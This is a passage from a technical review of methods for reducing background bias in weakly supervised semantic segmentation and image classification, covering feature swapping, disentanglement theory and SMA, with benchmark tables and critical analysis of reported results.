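| Baseline | 53.2 | 45.3 | 74.5 | 63.2 |
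| Frequency suppression | 71.3 | 59.4 | 76.5 | 65.4 |
| Magnitude mixing | 67.1 | 55.9 | 78.8 | 67.2 |
| Both | 76.2 | 63.9 | 79.5 | 69.5 |

Frequency suppression raised the precision of the raw maps by 18 points, but the gain shrank to 2 points after refinement, because attention also removed much of the spill from the baseline maps. The earlier argument that refinement cannot remove background applies to methods based on colour and position, but evidently not to attention.

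The benefit also varied by class. Frequency suppression alone raised raw precision from 56.4 to 92.5 per cent for sheep and from 59.7 to 90.7 for cows. For trains it rose from 39.2 to 54.5, and for boats from 18.9 to 33.3, so two-thirds of the area marked as boat was still not boat. The low starting values for cows and sheep suggest that how little ToCo's masks spill for these animals depends on the network as well as the photographs.

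### Generated backgrounds

Image generators can create a new background that blends with the object. In *Image Augmentation Agent for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use the language model GPT-4o to write background descriptions for each class and rate their quality. A diffusion model then generates a new image from the description and a map of the edges in the original photograph, or the pose if the photograph contains a person. A classifier trained on the original dataset scores each image, and the diffusion model generates new ones until one scores above 0.9.

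The segmentation network scored 69.3 per cent on the VOC validation images when trained without generated images and 69.1 when trained with unfiltered ones. Filtering raised the score to 71.7 and better descriptions raised it to 72.3, so most of the gain came from the filter.

This filter has the same weakness as CDA's cut-outs when the goal is to remove background bias. If the classifier gives a generated train on rails a score of 0.95 and one on a beach 0.70, only the train on rails enters the training set. GPT-4o's descriptions also have to suit the class, and the edge map can preserve the rails from the original photograph. Wu and colleagues wanted more varied training images, not unusual backgrounds in particular, and their higher scores do not show that the classifier relies less on context.

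Two recent classification methods change the background more deliberately. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) separates objects from backgrounds, fills in the missing regions and recombines the parts at random. It responds to the many earlier methods that need some training images in which the correlation between object and background is already broken. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) repaints the background of every Waterbirds training image four times, twice with water and twice with land, so the background no longer predicts the type of bird in the generated images. This method needs a mask of the bird and prompts that cover the relevant backgrounds, both of which are easier to obtain for Waterbirds than for VOC.

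Waterbirds also lets researchers measure accuracy separately on birds with an unusual background. The segmentation studies by Su, Kwon, Wu and their colleagues report their main results on the standard VOC and COCO images, without separate scores for bias-conflicting ones. An improvement on unusual scenes could easily have little effect on the overall scores. If 5 per cent of train images showed no rails and a method raised the IoU on them from 30 to 60 per cent, the score for trains would rise by roughly 1.5 points, and the mIoU over VOC's 21 classes by only 0.07 points.

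## Swapping disentangled features on deliberately biased data

Pasting needs an outline of the object, and a biased classifier may supply one that includes the background. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, avoided outlines by recombining images inside the network. Their method turns each image into two vectors, one meant for the object and one for the misleading cue, and trains a classifier on pairs of vectors from different images. They developed it for classification, and a later method adapted it to segmentation. (This is a different team from the Lee and colleagues who developed W-OoD.)

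### Biased digits, objects and faces

Lee and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. Two of them, Coloured MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, have ten classes each and are versions of the coloured digits and corrupted object photographs from *Learning from Failure*. The third, BFFHQ, contains real photographs of faces, which the classifier has to sort into young (aged 10 to 29) and old (aged 40 to 59). Nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men, so gender is the misleading cue.

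The share of bias-conflicting digits and objects is set between 0.5 and 5 per cent. At 1 per cent, 491 of the 55,000 digits in Coloured MNIST are bias-conflicting. For faces the share is 0.5 per cent, or 96 of 19,200 images. The digit and object test sets don't have the correlation. The face test set contains only young men and old women, so a classifier that relied entirely on gender would get every face wrong.

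### More repeats or more images

Reweighting methods such as *Learning from Failure* give more weight to the few conflicting images. Lee and colleagues suspected that a network would memorise these images. To test this, they separately varied how many conflicting images were available for training and how many appeared in each batch of 256. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Conflicting images in the dataset | Conflicting share of each batch | Coloured MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
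|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 83.77 | 46.99 |
| 5% | 1% | 77.97 | 36.66 |
| 1% | 50% | 67.19 | 33.08 |
| 1% | 1% | 49.91 | 23.98 |

A few conflicting images per batch from the larger pool gave better results than many from the smaller one. Each digit reappears about every four batches when 491 digits fill 128 places per batch, compared with about every 1,200 batches when 2,449 digits fill two places.

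Repetition still helped with the smaller pool, where raising the conflicting share of each batch to half added 17 points on digits and 9 on objects. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of number, because the more diverse pool is five times as large. Either way, a method that could produce new conflicting examples should do better than one that repeats the old ones. The aligned images contain plenty of differently drawn digits, so Lee and colleagues set out to reuse them.

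### Two encoders and a swap

The method uses two encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into a vector of features. One produces the intrinsic vector $z_i$, meant to describe the digit, and the other produces the bias vector $z_b$, meant to describe the colour. Each encoder has its own linear classifier, $C_i$ or $C_b$. Both classifiers receive the two vectors joined end to end, $z = [z_i; z_b]$, but the errors of $C_i$ adjust only the intrinsic encoder and the errors of $C_b$ adjust only the bias encoder.

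So far nothing determines which vector will hold the colour. The method relies on networks learning easy cues first, and it strengthens this tendency in the bias branch with a loss called generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient times $p^q$, where *p* is the probability of the correct label, so images that the branch already classifies confidently have more influence. The exponent *q* sets the strength of this effect.

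In the invented bird example, once the classifier had learned the background, the 95 matched birds had a probability of 0.95 and the five mismatched ones 0.05. The two groups' pushes on the background weight cancelled out, since 95 × 0.05 and 5 × 0.95 both equal 4.75. With *q* at 0.7, GCE multiplies the first push by 0.96 and the second by 0.12, leaving 4.6 and 0.6. The background weight therefore keeps growing, and the branch becomes more biased than ordinary training would make it.

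The intrinsic branch uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss (CE), multiplied by the difficulty weight $W(z)$ from *Learning from Failure*, with the bias branch in the role of the biased network. A blue zero, when most zeros are red, is hard for the bias branch and gets a high weight. With *y* as the correct label, the full loss for unswapped images is

$$L_{\text{dis}} = W(z)\,\text{CE}(C_i(z), y) + \lambda_{\text{dis}}\,\text{GCE}(C_b(z), y)$$

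where $\lambda_{\text{dis}}$ sets the importance of the bias branch.

The swap shuffles the bias vectors within a batch. Each intrinsic vector then has a bias vector $\tilde{z}_b$ from another image, whose label is $\tilde{y}$. The joined vector is $z_{\text{swap}} = [z_i; \tilde{z}_b]$, and its loss is

$$L_{\text{swap}} = W(z)\,\text{CE}(C_i(z_{\text{swap}}), y) + \lambda_{\text{swap}}\,\text{GCE}(C_b(z_{\text{swap}}), \tilde{y})$$

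If a red 0 receives the bias vector of a blue 1, $C_i$ must predict "0" and $C_b$ must predict "1". If the vectors are cleanly separated, the combination represents a blue 0. Since there are ten digits, about nine in ten combinations are bias-conflicting, compared with one in a hundred of the original images. With two groups of faces, about half the combinations are bias-conflicting.

These combinations contribute less to the swap loss than they would if all combinations were weighted equally. Each combination takes its weight from the image that supplied its intrinsic vector, and aligned images have low weights as long as the bias branch has a much lower loss on them than the intrinsic branch does.

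Swapping begins only after 10,000 training steps. Before that, both vectors are likely to mix digit and colour, so a swapped pair would represent a blue zero poorly.

### What each part added

The next table compares accuracy, in per cent, when 1 per cent of the digits and objects and 0.5 per cent of the faces are conflicting. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Training | Coloured MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Faces |
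|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.09 | 25.82 | 56.87 |
| Reweighting alone (*Learning from Failure*) | 61.89 | 33.07 | 62.2 |
| Two encoders, no swapping | 74.03 | 27.73 | 59.4 |
| Swapping from the start | 72.29 | 32.81 | 61.27 |
| Swapping after 10,000 steps | 81.73 | 36.49 | 63.87 |

The full method did best on all three datasets, although a competing method with a network designed to detect colour reached 87.4 on the digits. On faces, reweighting alone accounts for 5.3 of the 7 points gained over ordinary training. The remaining 1.7 points are weak evidence for claims about natural photographs.

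Lee and colleagues give two values for one number in the table. Their main results report 36.49 for the full method on Corrupted CIFAR-10, but their comparison of the separate parts reports 52.31 for what should be the same setting. The lower figure is more believable because it lies between their scores for 0.5 and 2 per cent conflicting images (29.95 and 41.78), while 52.31 would exceed even their score for 5 per cent (51.13). *CosFairNet* (2024) lists four scores for the method on the conflicting images of this dataset, and the highest is 46.40. The delayed start adds 19.5 points if the higher figure is correct and 3.7 if the lower one is.

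Lee and colleagues also write that swapping from the start of training makes results worse. That happened only on the digits, where accuracy was 1.7 points lower than without swapping, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On objects and faces, swapping from the start helped, though starting later helped more.

### How separate the two vectors are

To check whether the intrinsic and bias features were separated, Lee and colleagues compared each branch's accuracy before and after replacing the bias vector with one from another image. They scored the intrinsic branch on the digit, object or age, and the bias branch on the colour, corruption or gender of the image that supplied the bias vector. All figures are percentages.

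| Dataset | Intrinsic branch, original / swapped | Bias branch, original / swapped | Guessing the bias label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 76.08 / 71.40 | 98.07 / 94.29 | 10 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 35.63 / 35.14 | 74.16 / 76.46 | 10 |
| Faces | 57.40 / 58.40 | 49.00 / 51.60 | 50 |

Lee and colleagues take the small changes as a sign that the vectors are well separated. For digits this is reasonable, because the bias branch names the colour almost perfectly whichever digit accompanies it. On faces, the bias branch does no better than a coin toss at predicting gender. A branch that guesses will have the same accuracy after any swap, so the result is no evidence of separation. It also raises doubts about the weights *W*, which can pick out young men and old women only if the bias branch has learned gender. (It may have done so for the training faces and failed on new ones.)

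Some evidence points in the other direction. Lee and colleagues trained a decoder to turn the vectors back into pictures, and in their examples the gender of the face changes with the bias vector. A decoder can use information that a linear classifier misses, but these examples are selected and blurry.

The swap test has a further weakness that applies to digits too. It changes only the bias vector, so any colour stored in the intrinsic vector survives the swap. If the intrinsic vector of a red zero contains both the shape and some of the red, both still predict "zero" after the swap, and the loss does not penalise the encoder for keeping the red. Pasting a train together with its rails has the same problem. Only the conflicting images counteract it, and the method was meant to compensate for their scarcity.

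The leak was probably small for Coloured MNIST. When Lee and colleagues plotted the vectors in two dimensions, the intrinsic ones grouped by digit and the bias ones by colour. They acknowledge that complete separation is still difficult when conflicting images are very rare and the attributes are as complex as age and gender.

### Later tests of the method

The advantage over reweighting shrank when part of the same team repeated the comparison. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) ran both methods five times per dataset and averaged the best test score each run reached during training, which makes both methods look better than they would in use. They also tried both methods with a more strongly biased bias branch, trained only on images that most of five briefly trained biased networks classified with near certainty. The table gives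 accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and share of conflicting images | Ordinary | Reweighting | Swapping | Reweighting, stronger bias branch | Swapping, stronger bias branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, 1% | 51.14 | 76.81 | 79.99 | 81.17 | 82.11 |
| Faces, 0.5% | 55.64 | 65.19 | 62.08 | 67.36 | 67.56 |
| Faces, 5% | 82.88 | 79.80 | 80.68 | 85.48 | 84.84 |
| Dogs and cats with a colour bias, 1% | 48.06 | 71.72 | 65.74 | 81.52 | 80.74 |

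On digits, swapping's lead over reweighting fell from 20 points to 3, mainly because reweighting scored much higher this time. Reweighting alone was better on faces with the original share of conflicting images, and on dogs and cats. With the stronger bias branch, the two methods were within a point of each other in all four rows. Finding the conflicting images seems to matter more than recombining their features.

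Lee, Park and colleagues also noticed that biased networks trained from different random weights relied on different signs of gender, such as the lips in one network and the hairstyle in another. A single bias vector therefore may not capture all of a misleading cue. The same problem could arise with natural backgrounds, which include water, sky and shoreline and are at least as complex as a hairstyle.

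*Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) independently tested how these methods perform when the bias is less extreme. It distinguishes the magnitude of a bias, which is how strongly a cue predicts a label, from its prevalence, which is the share of images that contain a strongly predictive cue. Every image in the usual benchmarks contains such a cue, but in COCO the prevalence was only 0.08 for the link between men and skateboards.

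They then trained the swapping method on versions of the two artificial datasets with different kinds of bias. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on balanced test images.

| Bias in the training images | Coloured MNIST, ordinary / swapping | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary / swapping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 / 75.2 | 67.9 / 58.5 |
| Weak: each cue goes with its usual class half the time | 91.7 / 74.9 | 64.3 / 56.1 |
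| Strong but rare: one cue in ten predicts its class 98% of the time | 89.8 / 72.2 | 65.1 / 54.5 |
| Strong everywhere: all ten cues predict their class 98% of the time | 53.4 / 67.4 | 35.4 / 39.5 |

Swapping improved the score only in the last row. In the other rows, it lowered scores by between 8 and 19 points. Accuracy on the conflicting images also fell, so the classifier did not become more robust in exchange.

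Kuang and colleagues trace the failure to the difficulty weight. When an image has no misleading cue, and so is neither aligned nor conflicting, the bias branch has nothing easier to learn than the object. It therefore learns the object, its loss becomes small, and the weight makes the intrinsic branch ignore the image. But these images contain the most reliable information about the object. To fix this, they shuffle patches of each image before the bias branch receives it, which destroys the object's shape. With no bias in the training data, this raised the swapping method's accuracy on digits from 75.2 to 92.2 per cent.

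Their results on photographs are mixed. Compared with ordinary training, swapping left worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds almost unchanged (56.8 per cent against 56.5) and lowered accuracy on NICO, a set of animals in varied surroundings, from 42.6 to 39.7. On BAR, where each human action has a typical setting, it raised accuracy from 35.3 to 59.1. Lee, Park and colleagues had found almost no gain on BAR, but they started from a pretrained network that already scored 70.6 without correction.

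A loss of 19 points on unbiased digits is too large to dismiss, although Kuang and colleagues were promoting their own method and the baselines might have done better with more tuning. If the background counts in *Learning to Detour* are roughly right, VOC is closer to the rare-bias case than to Coloured MNIST.

### When factors can be separated at all

The swap works only if the network has separated the object from the background, and research on disentangled features gives reason to doubt that it will do so unaided. Features are usually called disentangled if changing one property of the scene changes only one part of the feature vector. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that images alone cannot guarantee this.

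A simple case shows why. Suppose images vary in two independent properties, size *s* and brightness *b*, each with the same bell-shaped distribution around zero. Define two new variables:

$$u = \frac{s+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variables *u* and *v* are also independent and have the same distribution as the originals, *s* and *b*. A model that builds images from *u* and *v* produces exactly the same collection of images as one that uses *s* and *b*, so no number of unlabelled images can provide evidence for one description over the other. But a change in size alone alters both *u* and *v*. The theorem extends this to any set of independent properties with a probability density, and constructs infinitely many tangled descriptions for each set.

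The result rules out a general guarantee, but the methods could still work in practice, since real images and real networks may favour the right description. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random starting weights and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers found no way to identify the models that separated features well without using labels, and no evidence that better separation let a later classifier learn from fewer examples.

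The theorem is about unsupervised learning, so it doesn't apply directly to the swapping method, which uses class labels and assumes that the misleading cue is easier to learn than the object. The method uses this assumption in place of a second set of labels. If a background is no easier to learn than the object, nothing in the method directs it into the bias vector.

Locatello and colleagues considered properties that vary independently, which rails and trains do not. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) showed that correlation makes disentanglement even harder for variational autoencoders, a common type of model that learns to generate images from variables it assumes to be independent. If the true properties are correlated, such a model can match the data perfectly only if its variables are entangled.

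Suppose half the images in a collection show trains and half show boats, and 95 per cent have the usual background, which is rails for trains and water for boats. A model with independent variables for object and background would fit this collection badly, because it would generate trains on water as often as trains on rails. If the second variable instead records whether the background is the usual one, it is independent of the object and the model fits perfectly. But this better-fitting description is entangled, because switching from train to boat while holding the second variable fixed also switches the rails to water.

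Träuble and colleagues confirmed the problem in 4,260 models, using pairs of correlated properties such as object size and viewing angle. The models' variables mixed the correlated properties, although some models could still handle combinations outside the training data in examples the researchers inspected. Using a small number of labels after training remedied the problem, as did training on pairs of images that differ in only some of their properties.

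The second remedy resembles Context Decoupling Augmentation, which gives the network the same street with and without a pasted train. Swapping vectors provides no such pair, because both vectors come from images the network already had. Any mixture of object and background information in those vectors carries over into the new combination.

### Combinations missing from training

Even well-separated features may fail when an object appears in a setting where the network has never encountered it. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports a test of this with simple shapes. Classifiers learned to name shape and size from the features of disentangled models, with certain combinations of the two held out. The models did well on a random test set, which contained familiar combinations, but their accuracy on the held-out ones was often no better than guessing.

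Montero and colleagues had already questioned the link between disentanglement and generalisation in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021). *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) cites that paper, among other works, for the point that disentangled features do not guarantee success on new combinations. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship as unclear, and cites later work by Montero and colleagues (2024) in which models with highly disentangled features failed when the properties interacted. Objects and backgrounds in photographs do interact, as when water hides part of a hull and reflects the rest.

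To measure what does help, Uselis and colleagues trained networks from random weights to name two properties of an image, such as shape and colour, while withholding some combinations. When each property had three values, and each value was shown with two of the other property's three, accuracy on familiar combinations was close to 100 per cent. On the withheld combinations, digit recognition fell by about 78 per cent. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one property fell much less, by 3 to 17 per cent, much as the easier cue survived in *Learning from Failure*.

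When the training set paired each value with only one other, using four times as many images barely helped, and accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60 to 80 per cent. Including more combinations helped a great deal, as the next table shows.

| Share of combinations in training | Features | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Do not reliably identify either property | About chance |
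| 25 to 75% | Identify both properties | 60 to 80% |
| Above 75% | Close to a sum of one vector per property | Above 90% on most datasets |

These results are, if anything, optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues deliberately favored the networks by choosing the version of each that scored best on the new combinations.

The sum in the last row matters because it makes new combinations predictable. If the features of an image are exactly an object vector plus a background vector, then

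$$f(\text{train, water}) = f(\text{train, rails}) - f(\text{boat, rails}) + f(\text{boat, water})$$

and the three combinations on the right are enough to work out the fourth. If the data contain only trains on rails and boats on water, the calculation is impossible, because any part of the train's vector could equally belong to the rails. Uselis and colleagues prove that, for additive features whose vectors are sufficiently independent, two partners per value are enough for a linear classifier to handle all the rest. With ten objects and ten backgrounds, that means 20 combinations out of 100.

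The proof assumes that features are additive. In the experiments, networks trained from scratch developed such features only after training on most of the combinations. Pretraining supplies part of this structure. In tests of pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2, with each value of a property paired with two values of another, the best network exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on at least one property in every dataset, but none was reliable on all of them. On computer-generated pictures of animals, every pretrained network identified the background with more than 90 per cent accuracy. All the pretrained networks improved when the classifier that used their features was trained on more combinations.

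Swapping helps with only part of this problem. The classifier $C_i$ is linear, so its score is the sum of one contribution from the intrinsic vector and one from the bias vector, and swapped pairs teach it to rely on the intrinsic vector. But the encoders still receive only real images, nearly all of them aligned. A blue zero may produce a different intrinsic vector from a red zero of the same shape, and swapping vectors between red and blue zeros would not reveal the difference. Pasting, by contrast, sends the new combination through the encoder. Recolouring a test digit and measuring how far its intrinsic vector moves would check for this difference directly.

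## Swapping object and background features for segmentation

Kwon and colleagues brought feature swapping to weakly supervised segmentation in *Learning to Detour*, the 2024 paper that the VOC background counts come from. Their method, Shortcut Mitigating Augmentation (SMA), turns each photograph into an object vector and a background vector, then trains the classifier on object vectors joined to the background vectors of other photographs. The classifier can then receive aeroplane features combined with grass features, even if no photograph in the dataset shows the two together. Unlike Context Decoupling Augmentation (CDA), SMA needs no outlines, so it can use photographs with several classes and objects of any size.

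### Two vectors from one feature map

Lee and colleagues' method for faces and digits uses a separate encoder for each vector. SMA uses a single ResNet-50 and takes two different weighted averages of its feature map. Two small modules called aggregators learn how much weight to give each position, whereas an ordinary classifier weights all positions equally.

Each aggregator gives every position a score and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With $z_p$ as the features at position *p*, and $o_p$ and $b_p$ as the weights from the object and background aggregators, the two vectors are

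$$z^o = \sum_p o_p\, z_p, \qquad z^b = \sum_p b_p\, z_p$$

(In practice each aggregator produces several sets of weights and averages the results. The background aggregator also receives features from shallower layers of the network, because a background can contain almost anything.)

Suppose an image has three positions showing a train, rails and sky, and the object aggregator scores them 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A feature with a value of 6 on the rails and 0 elsewhere adds 2.0 to a plain average but about 1.5 to the object vector. If the scores were 4, 0 and 0, the feature would add only about 0.1. Softmax weights never reach zero, so the object vector always includes some of the rails feature.

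The labels are meant to make one aggregator find the object and the other find the background. The same classifier *f* scores both vectors. It has to predict the image's class labels *y* from the object vector and zero for every class from the background vector:

$$L_{\text{cls}} = \text{BCE}(f(z^o), y) + \text{BCE}(f(z^b), 0)$$

Here BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss when each class has its own yes-or-no label.

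SMA's use of two aggregators and a zero label follows Zhu, She and colleagues (2021), in *Background-aware Classification Activation Map for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. They pointed out that every training image in object localisation contains an object, so the classifier never receives an example of pure background. It can therefore learn that a tree trunk is good evidence for a woodpecker and mark the trunk more strongly than the bird's tail. W-OoD supplies the missing examples by collecting photographs without any of the classes. Zhu and colleagues make them from the training images instead, by pooling the positions that seem to show background and treating the result as an image with no class. (They also train a separate background classifier, whose scores take the place of a threshold.)

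To push the two vectors further apart, Kwon and colleagues add the loss

$$L_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 - \cos(z^o_i, z^b_i)\right)$$

where *N* is the number of images. An image adds 2.3 to the sum if its two vectors have a cosine of 0.9, 0.7 if the cosine is 0.5, and nothing if it is zero.

### Shuffling within a batch

An ideal classifier would give the same prediction for a train whatever background vector came with it. To encourage this, SMA randomly reassigns the vectors within each batch and trains a second classifier, $f_s$, on the joined pairs:

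$$L_{\text{shuffle}} = \text{BCE}(f_s([z^o; \hat{z}^b]), y) + \text{BCE}(f_s([\hat{z}^o; z^b]), \hat{y})$$

The hats mark vectors and labels that come from another image. The first term pairs each object vector with a background vector from another image. The second pairs each background vector with an object vector from another image and uses that object's labels. The full loss is $L_{\text{cls}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{contr}} + L_{\text{shuffle}}$.

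The two terms of the shuffling loss produce the same kind of example, although Kwon and colleagues present them as shuffling in two directions. Moving a boat's background to a train gives the same pair as moving the train to the boat's background, and both are labelled "train". The second term therefore adds another random set of pairs and doubles the weight of the shuffling loss.

The shuffling loss does not adjust the background vectors. If it did, a background vector of water that happened to be paired with a train would change to make "train" more likely. This differs from the 2021 method, whose bias branch continues to learn from swapped pairs.

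SMA also leaves out the difficulty weights of the 2021 method, so all images count equally. This should avoid the problem that Kuang and colleagues traced to those weights on data with little bias, but it also removes the extra emphasis on bias-conflicting images.

Shuffling starts after epoch 6 of 10, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The delay has the same purpose as in the 2021 method.

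### How much the shuffling adds

Kwon and colleagues added the parts of SMA to IRN one at a time and measured the quality of its seeds on the VOC training images.

| Training | Seed mIoU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 48.3 | |
| Plus two aggregators with class and zero labels | 49.2 | 0.9 |
| Plus the cosine loss | 49.8 | 0.6 |
| Plus the first shuffling term | 50.9 | 1.1 |
| Plus the second shuffling term | 52.4 | 1.5 |

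Shuffling accounts for 2.6 of the 4.1 points. Oddly, the second term adds more than the first, although the examples are of the same kind. Perhaps the shuffling loss needed more weight. A run with the first term counted twice would test this. Part of the difference could also be chance, because Kwon and colleagues report one score per setting and no repeated runs.

Another experiment in the *Appendix for Learning to Detour* helps to show how much of the gain comes from new combinations of object and background. Instead of shuffling, Kwon and colleagues blended the joined vectors of two images:

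$$\tilde{z} = \delta z_i + (1-\delta) z_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \delta y_i + (1-\delta) y_j$$

If $\delta$ is 0.7 and the images show a train on rails and a boat on water, the blend contains 70 per cent of the train and 70 per cent of the rails, and its label is 70 per cent "train". The rails therefore predict the label as well as before. Yet this mixing raised the seeds' score from 49.8 per cent to between 51.2 and 51.5 per cent across five settings for how $\delta$ varies. More than half of the 2.6-point gain can evidently come from mixing that leaves objects with their own backgrounds. New combinations of object and background may explain the remaining point or so.

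Kwon and colleagues suggest that the blended version scores lower than SMA because mixed backgrounds make the object harder to distinguish. This may be true, but it does not explain why blending works as well as it does. Mixing features could improve a classifier for more general reasons, such as making it less likely to memorise particular images.

The starting time has a larger effect than any single part of the method.

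| Start of shuffling | Seed mIoU |
|---|---|
| Epoch 2 | 46.4 |
| Epoch 4 | 51.7 |
| Epoch 6 | 52.4 |
| Epoch 8 | 52.0 |
| Never | 49.8 |

Starting to shuffle at epoch 2 gives worse seeds than an ordinary classifier. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the vectors are still mixed at that point, and they found that further training brought no significant improvement. But starting earlier also makes shuffling last longer and begin at a higher learning rate, because the rate falls throughout training. Either could do harm even if the vectors were well separated. Measuring the separation at epochs 2 and 4, or starting to shuffle early with a lower learning rate, could distinguish these explanations.

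The weight of the cosine loss matters less. Seeds scored between 50.9 and 52.4 per cent with weights from 0.1 to 1, with the best score at 0.5. If Kwon and colleagues chose the weight and the starting time by seed score, they relied on the kind of hidden location information that Choe and colleagues criticised.

### Comparison with other augmentation methods

Kwon and colleagues compare SMA with other ways of varying the training images. Their scores for CutOut, Mixup, CutMix and CDA are identical to those Su and colleagues published in 2021. Independent runs would be unlikely to match all of them to the decimal, so Kwon and colleagues probably copied them. The only method they added to the comparison is Manifold Mixup, which blends features inside the network and scored 48.7.

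Copied scores are less reliable for comparison because small differences in code or training can change the result. The 48.3 for the ordinary classifier also matches the score in the original IRN paper, *Weakly Supervised Learning of Instance Segmentation with Inter-pixel Relations* (2019), while Lee and colleagues got 49.5 when they reran IRN for W-OoD. These two scores for the same method differ by 1.2 points, which is not much less than SMA's 1.6-point lead over CDA.

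It also affects the first line of the ablation. If the ordinary classifier scored 49.5 with Kwon and colleagues' own code, the aggregators and the zero label would add nothing, and the total gain would be 2.9 points instead of 4.1. The gain from shuffling would still be 2.6, because it is measured between versions of SMA. By the published figures, W-OoD's seeds are slightly better at 53.3, but they rely on additional photographs.

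### Rails in the object vector

Shuffling can teach the classifier to ignore the background vector, but it cannot remove background left in the object vector. Any rails stored there still come with the label "train" in every new pair, like the colour of a digit in the 2021 method. The loss could even increase the network's reliance on them. Once $f_s$ ignores the background half, it can predict the label only from the object vector, so anything in that vector that helps to predict "train" lowers the loss, whether it comes from a carriage or from the track beneath it.

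*Causal Prototype-inspired Contrast Adaptation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2024) uses a similar shuffle on aerial and satellite images. The rationale is that object and background features taken from biased images remain correlated, so the prediction should stay the same when the background features change. Shuffling removes the correlation between the two feature vectors, but not any correlation within one of them.

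In SMA, only the zero label can directly teach the network that rails are not a train, and only if the rails are in the background vector. In that case, any score that *f* gives to the rails raises the loss, much as it does when W-OoD trains on a photograph of empty track. Training can then lower the loss either by reducing the network's score for rails, which is the intended effect, or by making the background aggregator give less weight to the rails and more to the sky.

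The invented patch counts from the discussion of trains and rails show that the second response can be the easier one. In that example, a perfect patch classifier gave a train probability of 75 per cent to a carriage window, 90 per cent to a rail and 20 per cent to sky. Before the logistic function, these scores are 1.10, 2.20 and −1.39. Suppose a photograph contains equal amounts of all three, and each vector's score is the average over the patches it contains.

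| Object vector | Background vector | Score for rails | Object loss | Background loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Rails and sky | 2.20 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Windows | Rails and sky | Lowered to −1.39 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Windows and rails | Sky | 2.20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The correct division has the highest loss when the score for rails is unchanged. Lowering that score to the level of sky greatly reduces the loss, but moving the rails into the object vector reduces it slightly more. The cosine loss does not favour the correct division, because it is satisfied whenever the two vectors share no features, which is true in all three rows.

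The example shows only that the incentive can exist. Many photographs also show the front of a locomotive, which is better evidence than rails. The object aggregator could learn to concentrate on the front instead. In a real network, the scores and the weights of the positions change together during training, so the outcome may depend on which adjusts faster.

The 2021 method trains its bias branch to predict the label from whatever is easiest to learn, which draws cues such as rails into the bias vector. SMA instead trains the background vector to predict no class, so the more useful rails are for predicting "train", the stronger the pressure to remove them from that vector. A vector that perfectly satisfied the zero label would give *f* no evidence for any class, although Kwon and colleagues describe the background vector as correlated with the object.

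They offer a two-dimensional plot in which the object vectors and background vectors form separate groups. The labels and the cosine loss train the vectors to be different, so one would expect separate groups even if the rails were in the wrong one. A more informative check would be to train a simple classifier to detect track from each vector, using the background labels that Kwon and colleagues already had. If the object vector revealed the track as well as the background vector did, the separation would have failed. (Their attribution scores, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, do favour SMA over the other augmentation methods.)

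Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that SMA has difficulty separating "hard attributes". Part of the problem is that the cosine loss compares the two vectors of one image at a time and does not measure whether one predicts the other across the dataset. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods that penalise such dependence directly, using distance correlation, mutual information or maximum mean discrepancy, and combines them with oversampling to make the training data more balanced. The combination makes sense because forcing the two vectors to be independent when objects and backgrounds are correlated can itself mix object and background information, as Träuble and colleagues showed for generative models.

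As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of SMA and no method for weakly supervised segmentation that builds on its shuffling. Later attempts to remove familiar backgrounds have used other methods. For example, Zhang and Hsu trained two kinds of network to agree, and Baker and colleagues recombined images rather than vectors.

### From seeds to final masks

SMA changes only the classifier, so Kwon and colleagues could add it to several existing methods. Besides IRN and AdvCAM, they used PSA, an earlier method that also spreads labels to similar neighbouring pixels, and AMN, which trains a classifier for individual pixels. The table gives percentage mIoU on VOC without and with SMA. The seed and pseudo-mask scores are for training images, and the last column is for validation images.

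| Base method | Seeds | Pseudo-masks | Final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 48.0 / 51.4 | 61.0 / 64.1 | 61.7 / 65.9 |
| IRN | 48.3 / 52.4 | 66.3 / 68.6 | 63.5 / 68.6 |
| AdvCAM | 55.6 / 57.8 | 69.9 / 70.4 | not reported |
| AMN | 62.1 / 64.4 | 72.2 / 72.7 | 69.5 / 70.9 |

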